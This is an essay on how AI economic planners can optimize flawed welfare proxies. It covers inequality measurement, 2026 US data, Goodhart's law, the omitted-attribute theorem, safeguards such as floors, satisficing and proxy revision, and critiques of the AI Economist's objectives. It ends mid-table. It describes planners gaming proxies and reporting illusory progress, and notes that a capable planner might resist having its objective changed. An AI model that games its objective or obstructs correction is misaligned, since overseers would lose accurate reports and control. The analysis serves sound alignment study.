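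In 2018, Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated how all of national income was distributed, including the parts that never appear on a tax return. They found that average income per adult before taxes and benefits rose by 60% between 1980 and 2014. The bottom half's average stayed at about $16,000 a year, so its share of total income fell from about 20% to about 12%. After taxes and benefits, the bottom half's income rose by about 21%, but much of that gain was public health insurance rather than cash.

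Gerald Auten and David Splinter used much the same tax data but reached different conclusions in a 2024 paper. They estimated that the top 1% received about 14% of pre-tax income in 2019, compared with nearly 20% under the other team's method. They also found that, after taxes and benefits, the top share had changed little since the 1960s and real incomes had risen for every income group.

Much of the dispute is about unreported income. National accounts include a lot of business income that is missing from tax returns, and someone must have received it. Piketty, Saez and Zucman assign most of it roughly in proportion to reported business income, so a large part goes to the top. Auten and Splinter rely on random tax audits, in which many of the people who hid income had reported little, so they assign more of it to people further down the income distribution. Piketty and his co-authors reply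 that ordinary audits tend to miss the sophisticated methods that very rich people use to hide income.

The teams also differ on how to allocate government spending on things like schools and defense, and on how to group people, which matters because marriage has declined most among people with lower incomes. Better calculation can't settle all of these differences. But both teams find that the top share of pre-tax income has risen since 1980, so growth in the pre-tax mean overstates typical growth by either team's estimates. They disagree about how far the typical person lagged behind the mean and how much of that gap the government made up.

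An AI planner would adopt these accounting choices by using the data. If its per-person index counts public health insurance at its cost to the government, higher hospital prices will raise the measured incomes of the poor. The planner could report progress for the bottom half in a year when they received the same care and had no more money to spend.

### The United States in 2026

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much the economy would grow in a year at the same pace, so actual growth over the three months was about 1.1%. Investment and consumer spending both contributed. These rates vary a good deal from quarter to quarter. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*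 (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth quarter of that year.

Pay did less well. Prices rose faster than wages in the year to September 2026, so real average hourly earnings fell by 0.7% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Real average hourly earnings decreased 0.7 percent*). Real hourly compensation, which adds benefits such as employers' health insurance contributions, rose by 0.7% over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose by 2.4% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

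| US indicator | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP, annual rate | Third quarter of 2026 | +4.3% |
| Output per hour, nonfarm business | Year to third quarter of 2026 | +2.4% |
| Real hourly compensation | Year to third quarter of 2026 | +0.7% |
| Real average hourly earnings | Year to September 2026 | −0.7% |
| Labor share, nonfarm business | Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

It is therefore unclear whether real pay rose or fell, but it lagged behind output on both measures. Both measures are means, so a typical worker may have done worse than either average.

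The labor share is the part of output that goes to workers as compensation, and 52.7% is the lowest since the series began in 1947. It equals labor cost per unit of output divided by the price of that output, so it falls whenever prices rise faster than labor cost per unit. A falling share doesn't necessarily mean that workers are poorer. If it dropped from 60% to 52.7%, workers would break even if output per worker rose by 14%. The labor share helps explain why pay lags behind output, but it would make a poor objective, partly because a planner could raise it by destroying profits.

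Households kept spending partly by saving less. *The Economy* (2026), from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research group, shows that the saving rate fell from 5.6% of disposable income in January to 4.1% in September. It was still 4.1% in October, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). A household that reduces its saving rate by this much can spend 1.6% more on the same income.

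The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reads the lower saving rate as a sign that families were struggling to keep up with prices. People also save less when their investments do well, and Marketplace's *GDP is up 3.4%, but the savings rate is down* (2026) links much of the wealth that cushions higher-income spenders to AI-driven stock market gains. Both may have been happening in different households, and a single national rate can't separate them.

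Median household income rose 2.6% after inflation in 2025, the latest year available, to a record $87,460, according to the Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026). Contreras's report adds that income at the 90th percentile (the level that only the richest tenth of households exceed) rose by 1.7%, while income at the 10th percentile showed no significant change. In 2024, the 90th percentile rose by 4.2%, but neither the median nor the 10th percentile changed significantly, according to the Census Bureau's *Income in the United States*. So 2024 looked a little like Policy A and 2025 a little like Policy B, although the poor did not clearly lose in either year.

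The gap is wider over a longer period. The 2025 median was only 2.5% above its previous peak, in 2019, while output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, or about 15% over six years. The two series use different price indexes and cover different things, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### How much of this is due to AI

There is little evidence so far that the AI boom is to blame for these figures, although companies have spent heavily on data centers while pay has lagged. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that GDP is only about 0.3% higher than it would be without the data centers. Spending on data centers and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three quarters of that went to imports, which don't raise GDP because they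 are counted as investment and then subtracted as imports. When he includes the boom in stock prices, he estimates that GDP is about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower.

These effects are small and come from one model, as Furman stresses. They also leave out any productivity gains from using AI. But they make it hard to describe 2026 as a year in which AI greatly raised output and ordinary workers got none of the gain.

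In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effects on the labor market have been small and mixed, with some signs of harm to workers early in their careers. They think the recent pickup in productivity mostly has causes that predate generative AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, makes a similar point about the labor share in Roytburg (2026), *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, crediting automation, cost-cutting and capital spending over the past decade for the productivity gains behind record profit margins.

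AI may instead be affecting real pay through prices. Carollo and colleagues find that data center demand has raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs, and that software prices have risen too, by enough to raise headline inflation. But the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities attributes most of the inflation in the first half of 2026 to tariffs and to the war in Iran, which raised oil prices.

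The economist Noah Smith (2026) goes further in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, arguing that the boom is already helping ordinary people. He is replying to Krugman, who described AI as a technology "of, by and for oligarchs" that creates few jobs, and cited flat spending on nonresidential construction as evidence. Smith answers that job creation should be measured by employment. Construction employment has risen since late 2022, both in total and as a share of the workforce, with the largest gains among the kinds of workers who build data centers. Construction workers' real wages have also risen since mid-2022.

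Smith is right that employment is the better test of Krugman's claim about jobs. But some of these workers may have moved from other building projects. Furman calculates that real spending on nonresidential construction outside data centers and power fell by 13% over the past year. The Federal Reserve's higher interest rates, partly a response to the boom, also hold back homebuilding. Construction accounts for only about one in twenty US jobs, so even large gains there would hardly change the national median.

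Smith also thinks critics overlook the benefits to consumers. Like other free digital services, free chatbots barely show up in GDP or median income. But the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026) that the benefits most people have noticed are still very small, such as better web searches and amusing images. Surveys asking how much people would have to be paid to give up these tools for a month could help settle how large the benefits are.

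On the evidence so far, typical pay in 2026 lagged behind output and may have fallen slightly, mostly for reasons other than AI. We don't yet know whether the typical household's income fell, because the Census Bureau usually publishes median household income in September of the following year. A planner that resets policy every quarter would receive three more quarterly GDP figures before it saw the 2026 median.

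## Why a measure fails when it is maximized

In most of the cases above, averages diverged from typical welfare without anyone trying to maximize the averages. An AI planner can cause this divergence because it searches for the policy that scores highest, including policies that raise the score without helping anyone.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once officials relied on them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, patients' survival rates may be good evidence of their doctors' skill. But if doctors are paid according to those rates, they might turn away all but the healthiest patients,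 as *No Data in the Void* (Kasy 2019) points out.

Past data cover only policies that governments have tried, but an optimizer may choose a new one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore warns that a correlation between a proxy and a goal doesn't guarantee that maximizing the proxy will maximize the goal. It adds that not every proxy becomes harmful, since the result depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

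In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a useful measure can fail when it is optimized. Each could affect an economic planner.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The optimizer selects for errors | The tax schedule with the highest simulated score is often one whose benefits the simulation overestimates |
| It leaves the familiar range | Income and welfare rise together at ordinary working hours but not at extreme ones |
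| It acts on a symptom | Electricity use rises with output, so the planner subsidizes electric heaters |
| Other people game the measure | Officials whose budgets depend on reported growth exaggerate it |

### An example with income and leisure

Suppose a worker has 100 waking hours a week and earns $20 an hour, and their welfare is log(income) + log(hours of leisure). A planner can change how long the worker works, but its welfare measure counts only income.

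| Hours worked | Weekly income | Hours of leisure | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $400 | 80 | 10.37 |
| 35 | $700 | 65 | 10.73 |
| 50 | $1,000 | 50 | 10.82 |
| 65 | $1,300 | 35 | 10.73 |
| 80 | $1,600 | 20 | 10.37 |
| 99 | $1,980 | 1 | 7.59 |

If past data cover only weeks of 20 to 50 hours, income ranks every week in the data correctly. A planner that starts at 35 hours and maximizes income raises welfare at first, but it continues past 50 hours because income is still rising. At 99 hours, the worker is as badly off as someone with 50 hours of leisure and an income of about $40 a week. Working the last hour would add only $20, while true welfare would fall without limit as leisure approached zero.

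### The omitted-attribute theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this happens under quite general conditions. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, such as income, leisure and clean air. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives an AI system a proxy that includes only some of these attributes, and the system maximizes the proxy.

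If the system settles on a final state, every attribute the measure omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If the measure omitted leisure, for example, and any leisure were left, the system could turn some of it into income and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

This may be tolerable if the lowest possible level isn't very low. The paper's main theorem says when it isn't tolerable. True utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name if two conditions hold:

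- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The theorem applies to every proxy that leaves something out, even one that includes 99 attributes out of 100. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it a system could pursue some incomplete proxy forever without keeping utility down. Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. The more income people have, the less another dollar is worth compared with the leisure they give up to earn it.

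Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best choice sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only ad revenue and engagement quality would raise those two to about 7.1 and leave the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, true utility rose at first, leveled off and then fell. It eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the system maximized.

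### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that the proxy never changes and that the system can push it to the limit, but a planner that controls only bus fares can't take away all of anyone's leisure. The theorem also doesn't establish how soon the harm begins, which matters to a government deciding whether to use a planner for five years.

In the model, attributes compete for resources, but in reality improving one can also improve another. If healthy workers earn more, a planner that maximizes income has a reason to protect their health, but it has no such reason to provide medical care to retired people, who would earn nothing extra.

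The losses also depend on diminishing returns. If an hour of leisure were always worth the $20 the worker could earn in it, trading leisure for income would never do harm.

Finally, the model has one person with one utility function, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining many people's preferences to future work. But designers can apply the model to a society by treating each household's income as an attribute. The planner that raises the median by leaving two households with nothing then behaves as the theorem predicts.

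*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines when more optimization helps and when it hurts, treating the proxy as the true goal plus an error. Optimization stays useful if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error. As extreme errors become more common, further optimization first becomes useless and then harmful. For instance, suppose one in every hundred tax schedules scores far above the rest because of a flaw in the simulation, but would be useless in reality. A planner that tries 10 schedules has about a 10% chance of choosing a useless one, while a planner that tries 1,000 is almost certain to choose one.

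*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches the stronger conclusion, within its own model, that a sufficiently capable system maximizing the proxy will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an astronomical amount of information about what they want. The result concerns extremely capable systems, so it doesn't show that today's AI tax planners are dangerous.

### Maximizing employment

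Cesa-Bianchi, Colomboni and Kasy (2025) point out in *Adaptive Maximization of Social Welfare* that an algorithm in charge of unemployment benefits could maximize employment by making unemployed people as miserable as possible. Employment is open to this failure even though it seems like a safer target than income, since most people without work would like a job.

Suppose 100 people each have a job offer, and anyone who turns it down gets a benefit of $500 a month. Eighty people accept and 20 take the benefit. The algorithm then abolishes the benefit, and the employment rate rises from 80% to 95%, but nobody has gained a better option. Of the 20 people who were on the benefit, 15 now accept jobs they thought were worse than living on $500 a month, and five still have no job and have lost the $500.

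The cut may still be justified, because the government saves $10,000 a month that it could spend on something else. Suppose a dollar counts twice as much when it goes to these 20 people as when it goes to the treasury. The cut is then worthwhile only if their combined loss is below $5,000 a month. The five without jobs lose $2,500 in total, so the 15 new workers must lose less than about $167 each on average. Employment figures don't measure how much these workers lose.

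The government could find out by trying benefits between zero and $500. If all 15 took the jobs when the benefit was $400, the jobs must be worth at least $400 a month to them, so they would lose at most $100 each from the full cut. If they all refused until the benefit fell below $200, they would lose at least $300 each, and the cut would do more harm than good.

In *The Political Economy of AI*, Kasy (2024) discusses algorithms that match unemployed people to jobs. An employment agency that maximizes the share of its proposed matches that lead to employment, and penalizes people who refuse a match, may steer job seekers into jobs for which they are overqualified. They could lose skills and wages while that share rose.

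### Learning welfare by experiment

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues study how an algorithm could maximize welfare itself. In their basic model, people arrive one at a time and decide whether to buy something at a tax rate x. Each person is willing to pay up to v, a number between 0 and 1 that the government can't see. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues define the social welfare from one person as

welfare = tax paid + λ × (v − x) if the person buys, and 0 otherwise

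The buyer's gain is v − x, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on that gain relative to public revenue. A weight below 1 makes sense if the government will spend the money on people who need it more than the buyer does.

If someone buys at a tax of 0.5, the government collects 0.5 but knows only that v is at least 0.5. The buyer's gain could be anything from 0 to 0.5. To estimate the average gain, the government has to know what share of people would still buy at 0.6, 0.7 and every other higher rate. The average gain is approximately the sum of those shares, each multiplied by the step between rates.

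For example, suppose willingness to pay is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and λ is 0.7. The tax that raises the most revenue is 0.5, but the one that maximizes welfare is about 0.23. A planner that maximized revenue because revenue is easy to observe would set the tax more than twice as high as it should be.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. It divides the possible tax rates into a grid and picks a rate at random for each person.
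2. It records whether the person buys, and gives more weight to results from rates that it rarely picks, so that its estimates aren't skewed toward the common ones.
3. It uses the estimated share of buyers at each rate to calculate the welfare from every rate on the grid.
4. It picks rates with higher estimated welfare more and more often, but it always keeps some chance of picking any rate, including ones that look bad.

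A system searching for the best tax rate has to keep trying bad rates, because they provide information about good ones. Suppose the best tax rate is either 0.25 or 1. The difference in welfare between them depends on how many people would buy at the rates in between, even if all of those rates are clearly worse.

An algorithm's regret is the total welfare lost compared with using the best single rate from the start. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that, apart from a logarithmic term, worst-case regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of people, and that no algorithm can make it grow more slowly. If the algorithm could see its score after each choice and had a fixed list of policies, as it would when maximizing revenue or employment, regret would grow only in proportion to T^(1/2). Ignoring constants, regret for a million people would be 10,000 in the first case and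 1,000 in the second. Halving the average loss per person would take eight times as many people in the first case and four times as many in the second.

So welfare is harder to learn than an observable proxy, but an algorithm can learn it. The guarantee holds even if people's preferences shift over time, such as during a recession, although regret is still measured against the best constant rate. Learning can be faster if preferences follow a stable pattern and welfare, plotted against the tax rate, is concave, meaning it never curves upward. A different algorithm then narrows the range that contains the best rate, and its regret grows roughly in proportion to T^(1/2).

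The method needs changes if people's willingness to pay depends on their income, or if one person's choice affects others, as when it causes pollution. It also takes people's choices as evidence of what is good for them, which is doubtful for cigarettes or gambling. The designers still have to supply λ, and an extended version for income taxes needs a welfare weight for each level of earning ability.

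Experimenting also means charging similar people different taxes, sometimes at rates that the data already suggest are bad. Voters and courts may not accept that for an income tax. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues suggest more modest uses, such as setting subsidies for mosquito nets or financial aid for college students, where researchers already run experiments of this kind.

### Targets and official statistics

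So far the planner has been able to trust its data. But people who know that a figure will affect their careers or budgets may change the figure instead of the thing it measures.

In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compares official GDP with the night-time light that satellites record. Light tends to increase with economic activity and is hard to fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies report more GDP growth than democracies do, and Martinez estimates that they overstate yearly growth by about 35%. An autocracy whose economy grew by 3% a year would report about 4%. After 20 years, it would report total growth of 121% when the economy had grown by 81%.

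This evidence is indirect, since growth could produce less light in autocracies for other reasons. But differences in economic structure, urbanization and access to electricity don't explain the gap. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (2018), finds that the gap is larger when governments have more to gain from exaggerating, such as in low-growth years and before elections. It is also larger after a country loses eligibility for foreign aid and no longer benefits from looking poor. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez adds that the excess is concentrated in public investment and government consumption. Governments avoid inflating trade figures, which outsiders can check. Together, these patterns make deliberate exaggeration the most likely explanation.

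Democracies aren't immune. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* mentions Greek debt figures in 2009 and Argentine inflation figures in 2014.

China's local governments resemble an AI planner more closely, because they have had explicit growth targets and their leaders' careers have depended partly on meeting them. They also collected much of the data. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then party secretary of Liaoning province and later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador that GDP figures were "for reference only". He preferred other indicators, such as electricity use. The researcher Jeremy Wallace has also found misreporting by Chinese provinces.

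A planner that gave more money to provinces with higher reported growth would create the same incentive to exaggerate, even if its welfare measure were perfect. It would also mistake policies that make exaggeration easier for policies that cause growth.

### Floors and limits

One defense is to forbid certain outcomes and let the planner maximize within those limits. Suppose the planner in the five-household economy maximizes mean income but must not let any household's income fall below 10 thousand. This rules out Policies A and B, so the planner chooses Policy C. If the floor is 9 thousand, it chooses Policy A. A floor protects people only if the designers set it high enough and think of the right things to protect.

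The planner also has no reason to stay above a floor. If the worker in the earlier example must have at least 20 hours of leisure, a planner that maximizes income will leave exactly 20. The worker is then worse off than at the start, with 65. A strict floor can also be too rigid, because the planner will accept any loss elsewhere to keep one household from falling slightly below it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze a stricter limit, under which the planner must leave everything outside the proxy unchanged. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain. But the planner must identify everything it has to leave unchanged, which is difficult when the designers left those things out of the proxy because they were hard to list or measure. The rule also blocks worthwhile trades, such as raising the worker's hours from 35 to 50.

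### Stopping at good enough

Designers can also tell the planner to stop once its score reaches a target, an approach called satisficing. A target of $1,000 a week would take the worker to the ideal 50 hours, while a target of $1,600 would do more harm than good. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* offers some theoretical support by proving that, under certain conditions, even a poorly specified proxy can improve on the present situation if the system's capabilities are limited enough. This theorem, called "Goldilocks' Law", doesn't give designers a practical way to find the right limit. Kasy argues that there may be many settings where governments and companies should not deploy powerful optimizers at all.

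Satisficing gives up some benefits when the proxy is good, and it doesn't determine which acceptable policy the planner will choose. Policies A, B and C all raise mean income to at least 41 thousand. A planner that takes the first policy to meet that target could leave the poorest household with an income of 8, 9 or 18 thousand, depending on which of the three it checks first.

### Using several measures

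Policies that exploit a flaw in one measure will often score badly on another. If the planner must raise the mean, median and lowest incomes, Policy A fails on the median and the lowest, Policy B fails on the lowest, and only Policy C passes.

Each added measure can also rule out a good policy. A reform that lifted four households out of poverty and cost the median household $10 would fail this test. The measures may also all omit the same harm. For example, all three would rise if every household worked 80 hours a week. According to Kasy, an AI system can't solve this problem by learning people's priorities from their behavior, because that only lets it adjust the weights on outcomes that are already measured.

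### Revising the measure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is for people to check the results regularly and change the proxy. At each review, the new proxy should include the attributes that then matter most relative to the resources they use. When the worker works 35 hours, another hour adds about 0.029 to welfare through income and takes away about 0.015 through lost leisure, so it makes sense to maximize income for a while. At 50 hours the gain and the loss are equal, and the planner should stop maximizing income.

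In the model, regularly revising the proxy provably makes people better off if the planner doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough between reviews. If the planner adds 5 hours to a worker's week each year and people review it annually, they can stop it at 50 hours. If it raises the week from 35 to 80 hours before the first review, the worker is already worse off than at the start. Combining regular revision with the rule against changing anything outside the proxy leads to the best possible state in the model, but only under the assumptions behind both remedies.

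A real government can hold reviews only as often as new data come out, and median income figures come out only once a year. Slowing the planner down to match would also delay good policies, and frequent revisions make it harder for families and businesses to plan. People must also remain able to change the proxy. A capable planner might have a reason to prevent this, since a new proxy would usually lower its score on the old one.

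People may manipulate a new measure just as they did the old one. If a government judged local officials by electricity use instead of GDP, the officials would have a reason to inflate the electricity figures too, or to keep wasteful factories running.

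## AI planners trained on a stated objective

An AI planner's objective is a formula, so anyone can test it on made-up incomes before the planner sets any taxes. Researchers at Salesforce and DeepMind built the best-known planners between 2020 and 2022, and others have since built similar systems with language models. The planners' objectives have familiar names, such as "utilitarian social welfare", but some of the formulas favor policies that few people would expect from the names.

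### The AI Economist

The AI Economist sets income taxes in a simulated economy called Gather-Trade-Build. In the final version, described in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), four or ten workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, and trade them for coins. A worker can also use one unit of wood and one of stone to build a house, which earns the builder between 10 and 30 coins depending on skill. Every action takes effort, and building a house takes ten times as much as moving one square under the settings listed in an earlier version of the paper (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021).

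The workers choose their jobs. Those with little building skill learn to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled learn to buy materials and build. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end it divides the revenue equally among the workers. It can see what each worker owns and has earned, but not how skilled they are.

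A worker's utility is

u = (C^0.77 − 1) / 0.77 − L

where C is the number of coins the worker holds and L is the total effort so far. The exponent makes an extra coin worth less to someone who already has many, but only slightly. A worker with ten times as many coins as another still gets 59% as much utility from one more.

Both the workers and the planner are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, so they try actions and become more likely to repeat the ones that raise their score. Training them together is difficult. If taxes and effort sharply lower the workers' scores before the workers have learned to earn anything, they may learn to do nothing. And a planner that tries out taxes on untrained workers learns little about how trained workers respond to them.

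Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the system in two phases. In the first, the workers learned to earn a living without taxes, while the cost of effort rose gradually. The second phase, which lasted a billion steps, introduced taxes with a maximum rate of 10%, which also rose gradually. The planner at first set rates almost at random, so that the workers learned to respond to many different schedules. It then started to search for rates that raised its own score.

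The researchers trained separate planners on two objectives. One multiplies equality by productivity:

score = (1 − N/(N − 1) × Gini) × total coins

N is the number of workers. The factor N/(N − 1) makes equality exactly 0 when one worker has everything, even in a small group. The other objective, which Zheng and colleagues call utilitarian, averages the workers' utilities, weighting each in inverse proportion to the worker's coins.

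### How the AI Economist compared with other taxes

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with three alternatives: no taxes, a version of the 2018 US federal schedule, and the "Saez tax", which recalculates its rates from Saez's formula as incomes change. They first checked the planner in a much simpler economy, where 100 workers each choose their hours once and the formula is known to be optimal. The planner's tax rates were nearly the same as the formula's.

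In Gather-Trade-Build, the planner outscored the Saez tax on both objectives. The table shows the planner's lead on a map where workers could reach every area.

| Objective | Lead with 4 workers | Lead with 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Equality times productivity | 12% | 8.6% |
| "Utilitarian" | 8% | 2% |

One reason for the lead is that Saez's formula assumes one person's response to taxes doesn't affect anyone else's income. In the simulation, a higher tax on the top builder's income led that worker to buy less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, although they were far too poor to pay the tax.

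The formula also needs a value for the elasticity. The usual statistical method gave about 0.87, but the Saez tax scored best with a value of about 3. With the earlier example's a of 1.5 and no weight on top earners, the formula gives a rate of 43% for an elasticity of 0.87 and 18% for an elasticity of 3. Zheng and colleagues used the value that scored best, which makes the comparison fairer to the Saez tax.

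The comparison was less fair in another respect. According to the 2021 version, the Saez tax always used weights proportional to 1 divided by income, even when the researchers scored it on equality times productivity. They tuned its elasticity to that objective, but not its weights. Some of the planner's 12% lead may therefore come from being trained on the objective used for scoring, while the formula's weights reflected a different one.

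The choice of objective also changed the ranking of the other taxes. The Saez tax always scored higher than the US schedule on the utilitarian objective, but the US schedule often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers.

The planner's own tax schedules also sometimes depended on the objective. The two objectives led to similar taxes with four workers, but with ten workers, equality times productivity led to lower rates overall.

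### Tax gaming

Most real income taxes take a larger share of each extra dollar as income rises. With four workers, the AI Economist set its highest rates on middle incomes, between 39 and 160 coins, and its lowest on the brackets just below and above.

High earners learned to exploit schedules of this kind by moving income from one year to another. Suppose the tax is 10% on the first 40 coins, 50% on the next 120 and 10% on anything above 160. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 64 coins a year, or 128 in total. A worker who earns 320 coins in the first year and nothing in the second pays only 80. Under the US schedule, where rates rise with income, bunching income this way would raise the tax, and the workers didn't do it.

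The AI Economist lost revenue to this tactic but still collected more than the other taxes. Because the workers adapted during training, the planner's score reflected their gaming. A planner trained on workers with fixed habits would have overestimated its revenue. But these workers couldn't hide income the way real taxpayers sometimes do.

### What the researchers concluded

Zheng and colleagues don't recommend using these taxes in a real country. They point out that the simulation isn't based on real-world data, has very few workers, and assumes that everyone acts rationally. They also couldn't explain the tax schedules intuitively, which would be a serious problem for a government that had to defend them to voters. And they warn that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and then present the result as an AI system's neutral output.

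An early experiment with people gives another reason for caution. In the project's first paper, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), the planner improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the Saez tax when the workers were simulated. When people recruited online played for real money under one of the planner's schedules, the trade-off was about the same as under the Saez tax, but inverse-income-weighted welfare was higher. Whether the planner's schedule beat the Saez tax among people again depended on the measure.

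### What equality times productivity counts

Multiplying equality by productivity gives a rank-weighted sum of incomes, like Sen's measure. The richest person's income has a weight of exactly zero.

The Gini coefficient comes from the income gaps between people. When we multiply equality by total income, the total in the Gini's denominator cancels, leaving

score = total income − (sum of the gaps between all pairs) / (N − 1)

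Now rank everyone from the poorest (i = 1) to the richest (i = N). Person i is the richer one in i − 1 pairs and the poorer one in N − i pairs. One more unit of income for this person widens the first set of gaps and narrows the second, so the sum of the gaps changes by (i − 1) − (N − i), or 2i − N − 1. Total income rises by 1. The effect on the score is therefore

weight = 1 − (2i − N − 1) / (N − 1) = 2(N − i) / (N − 1)

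For the richest person, i equals N and the weight is zero. In the five-household economy the weights are 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, so Policy C scores 2 × 18 + 1.5 × 25 + 31 + 0.5 × 38 = 123.5. Doing nothing scores 100, Policy A scores 94 and Policy B scores 105. Policy A raises total income by 50 thousand and still comes last, because household 5's gain of 53 thousand adds nothing to its score.

If a fire destroyed 60 thousand of household 5's income, leaving it level with household 4, the score would stay at 100. Productivity would fall from 200 to 140 thousand, but equality would rise from 0.5 to 0.71, which exactly offsets the fall. This objective therefore gives a planner no reason to cause or prevent such a loss.

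Whether the richest person has a weight of zero or slightly more hardly matters in a country of millions, but in a simulation with four workers that person is a quarter of the population. The four weights are 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0, so a coin shared equally among the workers adds 1 to the score. Taking that coin from the richest worker subtracts nothing, so the whole transfer also raises the score by 1. The planner should therefore tax this worker as heavily as it can without reducing revenue or harming the others. When it sets a low rate on high incomes, it does so to protect that revenue or the workers who sell materials to the builder.

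The objective also leaves out effort. If two tax schedules leave everyone with the same number of coins, they get the same score, even if the workers have to work twice as hard under one of them. The workers care about effort and can respond by working less, which limits how far the planner can push them. But the planner takes account of their exhaustion only when it reduces the number of coins.

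A designer might multiply equality by productivity to avoid deciding how much each person should count, but the multiplication settles that question anyway.

### What the "utilitarian" objective counts

The second objective in *The AI Economist* favors workers with fewer coins, so it isn't utilitarian in the usual sense. The paper's data archive uses the more accurate name "inverse-income weighted utility". Unlike the first objective, it includes effort. Its weights depend on the same coins that determine utility.

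Suppose one worker has 1 coin, another has 10, and effort has no cost. Their utilities are 0 and 6.35. Their weights are proportional to 1 and 1/10, which become 10/11 and 1/11 when scaled to sum to 1. The score is 6.35 / 11, or about 0.577.

Now the richer worker's coins double to 20, while the other worker still has 1. The richer worker's utility rises to 11.74, but their weight falls to 1/21. The planner's score therefore drops to about 0.559, even though one worker has gained and neither has lost.

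This happens because the extra coins shift weight to the poorer worker, whose low utility pulls the average down. With two workers and no cost of effort, the score starts to fall once one worker has about eleven times as many coins as the other. The planner might then prefer a tax that discourages the richer worker from earning, even if the tax raises no money for anyone else. By contrast, equality times productivity stays the same when the richest worker gains coins.

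Whether the real planner had this flaw depends on when it calculated the weights. If it had fixed them at 10/11 and 1/11 before the richer worker's gain, the score would have risen to 1.07. The papers' text describes the weights as inverse pre-tax income, but their formula divides by the coins each worker holds. Pre-tax income and coins held are equal in the example if there are no taxes and both workers started with nothing, so the score falls under either definition when the weights are recalculated after the gain.

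The formula leaves out when the coins are counted. They can't be counted at the start of a run, because every worker starts with zero and the formula would then divide by zero. The most natural reading is that the weights change as the workers earn. The planner's reward function would show whether this is right, and it is in the public code, *Foundation + AI Economist*, which Salesforce archived in November 2023. Until someone checks, the 8% lead on this objective shouldn't be taken as proof that the workers were better off. Each worker's coins and effort would be better evidence.

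Applied to the five-household economy, again without effort, the two objectives agree on the best policy but not on the rest.

| | Equality times productivity | Inverse-income-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 12.5 |
| Policy A | 94 | 11.6 |
| Policy B | 105 | 11.4 |
| Policy C | 123.5 | 16.3 |

If Policy C were politically impossible, the first objective would select Policy B and the second would select no policy. The second score also has the flaw, since it would fall slightly if household 5's income tripled from 100 to 300 thousand and no other income changed.

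### Democratic AI

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind tried to avoid choosing such a formula by training a planner to win votes from the people its policy affected (*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022).

The experiment used an investment game for four players. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same smaller amount, such as 2 or 4 coins, though in some games all four receive 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a shared fund, which grows by 60%, and keeps the rest. The planner then decides how to divide the fund among the players.

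Koster and colleagues compared the planner with three simple rules. The table shows the payouts under each rule if the richer player puts in 5 of their 10 coins and the other three each put in their 2 coins. The fund is then worth 17.6 coins.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
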